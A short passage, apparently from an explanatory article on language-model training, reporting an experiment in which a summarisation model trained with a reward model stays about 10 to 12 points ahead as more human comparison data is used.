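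Their theory also predicts that the advantage should vanish with enough human comparisons, because the data would then determine what to write in every situation. They tested this by training on increasing shares of the summarisation dataset, and the version with the reward model stayed about 10 to 12 percentage points ahead throughout. They think the dataset, though large by the standards of human annotation, is still much too small for the gap to close.
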